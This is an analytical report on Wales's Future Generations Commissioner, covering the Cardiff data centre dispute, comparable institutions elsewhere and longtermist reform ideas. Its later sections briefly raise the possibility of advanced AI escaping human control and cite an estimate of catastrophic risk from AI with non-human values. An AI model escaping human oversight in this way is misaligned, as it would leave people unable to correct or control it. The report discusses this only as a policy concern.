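**Integration** concerns how the scheme affects other goals and other bodies' objectives. The scheme might help the goal of a prosperous Wales but make it harder for patients and staff to reach the hospital. That loss is smaller than it sounds because the council withdrew the site's public bus services in 2023, citing low demand and budget pressure, though residents still called the park and ride a "lifeline". The council also has a financial interest in the scheme because it would receive the money from the sale.

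The members of Cardiff's Public Services Board could collaborate to work out where hospital parking should go and how much air pollution the area can tolerate before anyone decides on the application. But the board has no power over the grid connection, and the delay in getting it creates the need for gas.

**Involvement.** Public Notice Portal's *Notice of application for planning permission accompanied by an environmental statement* gave residents 30 days to comment and offered the environmental statement free in electronic form or printed for about £750. The Senedd petition *Stop Cardiff Council from replacing the Pentwyn Park and Ride* states that an earlier consultation was "overwhelmingly negative" but that the developer went ahead with plans to remove the park and ride. The petitioners asked the minister to take over the decision. Woodgate reports that the Senedd rejected a petition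 against the scheme as "a matter for the local authority".

More than 3,000 objections followed, according to Gogarty (2026), in *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre’s only supporter*. The council listed two comments in support but seems to have misclassified one. A Facebook account that praised the scheme had a profile picture that an online detector flagged as AI-generated, but the developer's representatives said they had nothing to do with the account. Shipton (2026), in *MP urged to reconsider her backing for controversial data centre*, reported that Jo Stevens, the local Labour MP, backed the scheme and was thought to be the first elected politician to do so.

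The council's planning officers recommended approval despite the objections, and ministers could still grant it. The figures make a stronger case for refusing the gas plant than for refusing the data centre, but the Act does not rank the considerations, so the decision is not automatic.

### Who decides, and where the commissioner can act

Ministers issued a holding direction in September (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). They then "called in" the application, which means that they will decide it themselves. They did this less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet on 12 November (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). Walker made his call more than a week later, so he did not cause ministers to call in the application.

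Ministers can call in an application without opposing it. When they took over a decision on a radar station in Pembrokeshire in July, they wrote that the test was whether the scheme was of "more than local importance" and that calling it in implied no view on its merits, according to Swansea Bay News' *Welsh ministers seize DARC radar decision days before council vote*.

Several other bodies also have a say over Cardiff East:

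| Decision | Who makes it | Does the Act bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the land | Cardiff Council | Yes |
| Planning permission | Welsh Ministers | Yes |
| Pollution permits | Natural Resources Wales | Yes |
| Grid connection | Network companies and the national system operator | No |
| Growth zone policy | UK Government | No |

Walker can only offer advice on the planning decision. His stronger option is Project Ynni, the section 20 review of energy policy that he announced in July. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) says the review will look at how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy and infrastructure, which is broad enough to include electricity demand from data centres. Ministers would have to respond to any recommendation he made about that demand. The review may well finish too late to affect the Cardiff East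 decision, but it could shape the guidance for later schemes.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

The office's work on AI has concerned employment, public services and the environment. Neither commissioner appears to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI systems might escape human control, on their use to make weapons, or on how developers should test their most capable models. Walker's foreword to the *Future Generations Report 2025* sets out aims that include reversing nature loss, reducing poverty and preventing ill health. Welsh public bodies can pursue all of these with powers they already have.

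The division of powers explains part of this. National security, product safety and most regulation of the internet are reserved to the UK Parliament, and the UK Government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The Act does not bind the companies that build those models, so the commissioner could ask for safety tests before a model's release but could not require them.

That is only a partial explanation. The health service and much of emergency planning are Welsh responsibilities, so the commissioner could ask whether hospitals and councils are ready for an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered disease. Those questions fit the duty to encourage long-term thinking and prevention at least as well as a dispute over a car park does. The office's small budget gives it reason to choose subjects where it has some influence, but it could ask these questions without new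 powers.

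## The office as a model for other governments and for protecting the far future

Israel and Hungary had institutions for future generations before Wales did, although The Good Lobby describes Wales as the first country in the world with "a dedicated system and institution" for them. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, whose head could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in most fields outside defence and foreign affairs. His term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and the Knesset later repealed the law. Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 who, unlike the Welsh commissioner, could investigate complaints from the public and join court cases. Since 2012 the post has been a deputy's job inside the general ombudsman's office, with weaker powers. Malta's Sustainable Development Act of 2012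 also provides for a guardian of future generations. Wales appears to be unique in combining a free-standing commissioner, a duty on dozens of public bodies to set long-term objectives, and an auditor who checks them.

### Lord Bird's bill at Westminster

John Bird, founder of the Big Issue magazine and a member of the House of Lords with no party, introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill for the UK in January 2020. He later told peers that it started "very much as an imitation" of the Welsh Act (Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate*, 2022). According to UK Parliament (2021), the first version would have created a single commissioner and required companies to consider their effect on the country's well-being. The 2021 version replaced the commissioner with a commission and covered private companies only where they carry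 out public functions.

*Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (Bird, 2021) describes a scheme with mostly the same structure as the Welsh one. It keeps the Welsh duties on public bodies, the office's role as a "guardian" and a body's right to decline recommendations for good reason. Ministers would choose the well-being goals after a public consultation, whereas the Welsh goals are written into the Act.

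The main change was enforcement. Six months after making a recommendation, the commission could open an investigation into a body it suspected of breaking the law. It would send the body a draft report, allow at least 28 days for a reply, and could then ask the High Court to order compliance. Individuals could sue as well. The court could also fine the body, and the money would have gone to the commission, giving it a financial interest in finding breaches.

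Bird also wanted government to assess the effects of any change in spending or policy over at least 25 years, or publish its reason for not doing so. After each election, ministers would report on risks over the same period, including unlikely but severe ones. Bird wrote that this would improve the UK's preparedness for existential risk, and pointed out that the National Risk Register then covered only the next two years. He wanted the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, to use "superforecasting" for horizons beyond 25 years. Superforecasters are people with the best records in prediction contests, but most questions in those contests were about events a year or so away, so there is little evidence that their methods work over decades.

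Lord True, who responded for the government as minister in June 2021, liked the bill's aims but objected to how it would pursue them. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord True contributions to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2021) records his argument that commissioners with seven-year terms and enforcement powers might "embed a particular view of the future", whereas reconciling different views was Parliament's job. He thought a commission could let departments "off the hook" by doing their thinking for them. He also found it hard to see how courts would enforce the bill's duties.

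The second of these worries is the weakest, since the bill placed duties on the departments themselves and made a minister in each responsible for future generations. The enforcement point is harder to answer. Lord Thomas, the former Lord Chief Justice, supported the bill but warned in the same debate that the duties in the Welsh Act might not be clear and specific enough, according to Parallel Parliament. Bird had copied much of that wording and attached court orders to it, but the threat of a fine doesn't make a vague duty clearer. Baroness Watkins, who was also sympathetic, conversely worried that so much detail could constrain later governments.

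The Lords passed the bill on 4 February 2022, according to FDSD's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022), and Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, took it up in the Commons. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that spring. Bird introduced it again in July 2022, and Parallel Parliament lists that version as no longer before Parliament. Bills from individual members rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time, so MPs never had to decide whether to pass it.

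### Scotland and Ireland

The Scottish National Party government promised a well-being and sustainable development law in 2021, consulted on one in 2023 and then dropped it. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill in March 2025.

North Edinburgh News' *Boyack 'extremely disappointed' that future generations bill voted down by committee* describes Boyack's proposed commissioner as modelled on the Welsh one, but her bill did not copy the system around the Welsh office. A parliamentary official who worked on the bill told the committee examining it that Boyack had considered the Welsh approach and thought it would not translate well. Scotland's public sector is much bigger, and a commissioner would need far more staff to examine every public body's objectives. Her bill therefore included no national goals or objectives for individual bodies.

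| | Wales | Bird's 2021 bill | Boyack's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | One commissioner | Commission of experts and young people | One commissioner |
| Funding | Welsh Ministers | UK public funds | Scottish Parliament |
| Duty on public bodies | Set and pursue objectives | The same, plus 25-year impact assessments | Have "due regard" to well-being and sustainable development |
| If a body ignores the office's findings | It must give reasons | Court order, possible fine | No formal sanction |

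Lawyers from the UK Environmental Law Association told the committee that "due regard" could be reduced to "a note in a meeting minute". Boyack replied that the public sector equality duty uses the same standard and has had a large effect. Her commissioner would have been stronger than the Welsh one in one respect, with explicit power to investigate a single decision and summon witnesses.

Of the 41 people and organisations who answered the committee's questionnaire, 28 wanted a commissioner. But in December 2025 a majority of the committee recommended stopping the bill. The Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* gives cost, duplication and lack of need as the main concerns.

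The bill's financial memorandum put the commissioner's running costs at between £676,000 and £1.75 million a year, for an office of four to 15 people. That is 4% to 11% of the £16.6 million that the Parliament's existing officeholders had requested for 2025–26. The economist David Bell thought the estimates of public bodies' costs were much too low, because they assumed that the new duty would need no more training and data than a narrower law about Scotland's islands. Calvin Jones told the committee that the Welsh office received around £4 million a year, but that figure is doubtful. He had given the Senedd inquiry a figure of £1.6 million, which fits much better with the Welsh staff costs of almost £1.8 million that the memorandum records for 2023–24.

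Scotland's children's commissioner objected that the new office would have nearly the same powers as her own to review law and conduct investigations. The committee listed eight bodies whose work might overlap with the new post. It acknowledged that it had not analysed the overlap, but concluded that the evidence showed no gap for a commissioner to fill. That conclusion was too strong, because Max French, an academic who co-wrote a study of the options, had told the committee that Scottish law contained no general requirement to consider future generations, apart from a limited duty in a 2020 consumer law.

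Whether a commissioner was needed depended on a test that the Parliament adopted in September 2025, almost six months after Boyack introduced her bill. The test allows a new commissioner only as a "last resort", once other models have proved insufficient. French's study, which Carnegie UK, Oxfam Scotland and other groups commissioned, compared six models and found that a commissioner would have the greatest impact at the highest cost. It suggested that auditors could do part of the job for £200,000 to £250,000 a year, but Audit Scotland said it had not produced those figures and that extra duties without extra money could dilute its work. Ministers preferred to reform the National Performance Framework, their set of national outcomes, although another committee had called its use "patchy and mixed". Few proposals for a commissioner would pass this test, because a government can nearly always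 promise to improve something it already has.

The Welsh record also counted against the bill. The committee quoted the Auditor General for Wales's finding that the Welsh Act had not driven system-wide change, and the children's commissioner's office pointed out that the Act's requirements were stronger than those in Boyack's bill. This is a good argument against her bill, but it doesn't show that Scotland should avoid a fuller law like the Welsh one.

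On 22 January 2026 the Scottish Parliament rejected the bill by 91 votes to 25. Pickering reports in *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* that Boyack accused the SNP of breaking a manifesto promise weeks before an election. The committee had asked ministers who would provide guidance and oversight without a commissioner.

In Ireland, the member of parliament Marc Ó Cathasaigh made a more cautious proposal for a temporary commission that would take a year to advise on creating an ombudsman for future generations. The Oireachtas's *Commission for Future Generations Bill 2023* (2024) records him saying that the idea began in a conversation with Jane Davidson and that his bill was less ambitious than the Welsh law. A committee examined the Irish bill in October 2024, but it had not passed when a general election ended that parliament the next month.

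### The United Nations and the European Union

UN member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution. The declaration is a political commitment that is not legally binding, and it does not require any country to appoint a commissioner. Member states committed to using foresight in planning, preparing better for global shocks and coordinating long-term policy across government. They also agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

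Wales is not a UN member and had no vote on the declaration. Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations, according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). Wales mattered mainly as an example. *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report in which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the declaration, cited countries that already had future generations commissioners. The Good Lobby writes that the declaration "further cemented" the Act's global influence. The Act plausibly influenced the general idea of the declaration, but it is hard to show that it influenced any particular commitment.

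Guterres also proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations. The declaration only takes note of this proposal, according to the UN's implementation page, *Paragraph 32(a)*. The UN announced in October 2024 that he would appoint someone, and officials prepared terms of reference and a budget. In June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post, and in August 2026 Tilbury reported that it was on hold and still vacant. Before the summit, the Blavatnik School of Government (2024) had warned that implementation "will not be automatic" and recommended an envoy and a forum where countries could exchange ideas.

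Campaigners want donors to pay for the envoy instead. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* argues that an envoy funded by philanthropy would be good value even while the UN is cutting costs. This could fill the post sooner, but an envoy who speaks for people without money or votes would depend on the foundations that chose to pay. Meanwhile, the Secretary-General's office has been setting up a cheaper network of staff across UN bodies, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026.

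In March 2026 the European Commission published its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness. The Good Lobby found that the strategy lacked enforceable measures and relied instead on dialogue and the sharing of good practice.

### What longtermists propose

The Welsh Act does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. A person can agree that we should leave later generations able to meet their needs without thinking that the number of people who might ever live should dominate today's decisions.

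Tyler John and William MacAskill do argue from those numbers in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it still has hundreds of thousands of years ahead, and future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. Governments neglect them, in John and MacAskill's account, because officials know little about the distant future, feel weak motivation to care about it and work in institutions that reward quick results. They propose four remedies:

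- research institutions inside government that study long-term trends;
- assessments of how new laws would affect posterity;
- citizens' assemblies with a mandate to consider future people;
- a legislative chamber devoted to future generations.

None of these is a commissioner. Wales has a modest version of the first in its Future Trends Report, and Bird's bill would have brought the second to the UK. The last goes far beyond anything in the Act because its members would have power over legislation.

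Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan stayed closer to existing practice in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2018). They started from catastrophic risks, particularly those from new technology, and compared institutions in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales to find out why some had lasted and others hadn't. They could study the design of the Welsh office but had little record to judge it by, since Howe had been in office for only about two years. Their work was closely connected to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of MPs and peers with no formal powers that formed in 2017. The group supported Bird's bill, which combined the Welsh institutional model with a concern about existential risk.

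### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Unlike voters, people not yet born cannot choose or remove their representatives, and they cannot object when a commissioner misjudges what they need. Howe opposed the M4 relief road on their behalf without being able to ask whether they would have wanted it.

In the notes to his bill, Bird relies on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson to defend representing future generations. Thompson doubts that parents' concern for their children is enough, because family ties weaken with each generation while some policies have their largest effects a century later. He also doesn't think inherited knowledge and wealth will make up for irreversible environmental damage. Bird adds that past generations wiped out 60% of all animal populations between 1970 and 2014, but this misreads the WWF's index, which measures the average decline in the size of monitored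 vertebrate populations. Thompson answers the objection that we don't know what future people will want by saying that some of their needs are predictable, since nobody will want foul air or chronic disease.

This reply works for pollution but is less helpful where future people would disagree with each other, as they might about a road. Thompson's proposal in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) is narrower than Bird's use of it implies. He wants living citizens to act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep control over their own decisions. A commissioner who followed him would focus on choices that are hard to reverse and leave most others to elected politicians.

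The authority a representative needs also depends on the representative's powers. Courts appoint guardians for infants without their consent, but judges supervise the guardians. Ministers and the Senedd supervise the Welsh commissioner, who can only advise, so future people's lack of consent is a fairly mild problem in Wales. It is more serious for Bird's commission, which could have taken a council to court, and Lord True's complaint about embedding one view of the future has some force there. The problem is greatest for John and MacAskill's legislative chamber. They would choose its members by lot, which would reduce the influence of parties and elections, but the members would still be people alive today.

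### Holding out under pressure

An office that can only advise is easy to ignore, but the stronger offices in Israel and Hungary did not last. Members of the Knesset came to resent the commissioner's ability to interfere in their work and objected to the cost. Hungary's ombudsman lost his separate office after a new government rewrote the constitution. The Welsh office has survived for ten years and a change of governing party, perhaps partly because it threatens ministers less, though three cases are too few to prove a pattern.

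Supporters of advisory offices reply that reputation can substitute for power. Colin Reid, an environmental lawyer, told the Scottish committee that a respected commissioner can achieve a lot with "a quiet word" or a public statement, but that bodies also need to know that someone will make something happen. An office that relies on its reputation is weakest when a government badly wants to do something, because ministers then care least about criticism.

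Moving the budget from ministers to parliament, as Boyack proposed, would remove one source of pressure on the office but would not protect it from a hostile majority. The UK has no entrenched constitution, so an ordinary Act of Parliament could abolish even a commission with Bird's court powers. Stronger powers would help mostly while enough politicians still wanted the office to exist.

### Decades, extinction and AI

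The Welsh Government's guidance on the Act expects public bodies to look at least ten years ahead and preferably 25. John and MacAskill's argument covers hundreds of thousands of years, but the shorter horizon may not be the main obstacle to protecting the far future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next century. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, higher than for any other single cause. These figures are his own judgements, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, much of the danger could fall within a few decades, and a commissioner who cared only about people born by 2050 would have reason to work on it.

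The well-being goals are a bigger obstacle. None of them mentions extinction or catastrophe, and the goal of a resilient Wales is mostly about ecosystems. The goal of global responsibility involves considering whether an action helps well-being worldwide, so it could cover catastrophic risks, but nothing directs a public body to look for them. That may be another reason the Welsh office has said nothing about losing control of AI.

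Bird's bill dealt with this better than the Act does. It would have required UK ministers, who hold most of the relevant powers, to report on severe but unlikely risks. His commission was less well suited to judging that report. It would have had one expert from each UK nation and several young people, with no guarantee that any of them understood AI or engineered diseases.

Longtermists could accept these limits and still value a general office because it may accustom officials to thinking about people not yet born. But that habit could just as easily lead to better flood defences and no work on extinction. For AI, a specialist body such as the AI Security Institute is likely to learn more about the danger than a commissioner could. A commissioner could still ask whether ministers act on what the specialists find. That takes less technical knowledge and resembles what the Welsh commissioner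 already does in section 20 reviews of public bodies.
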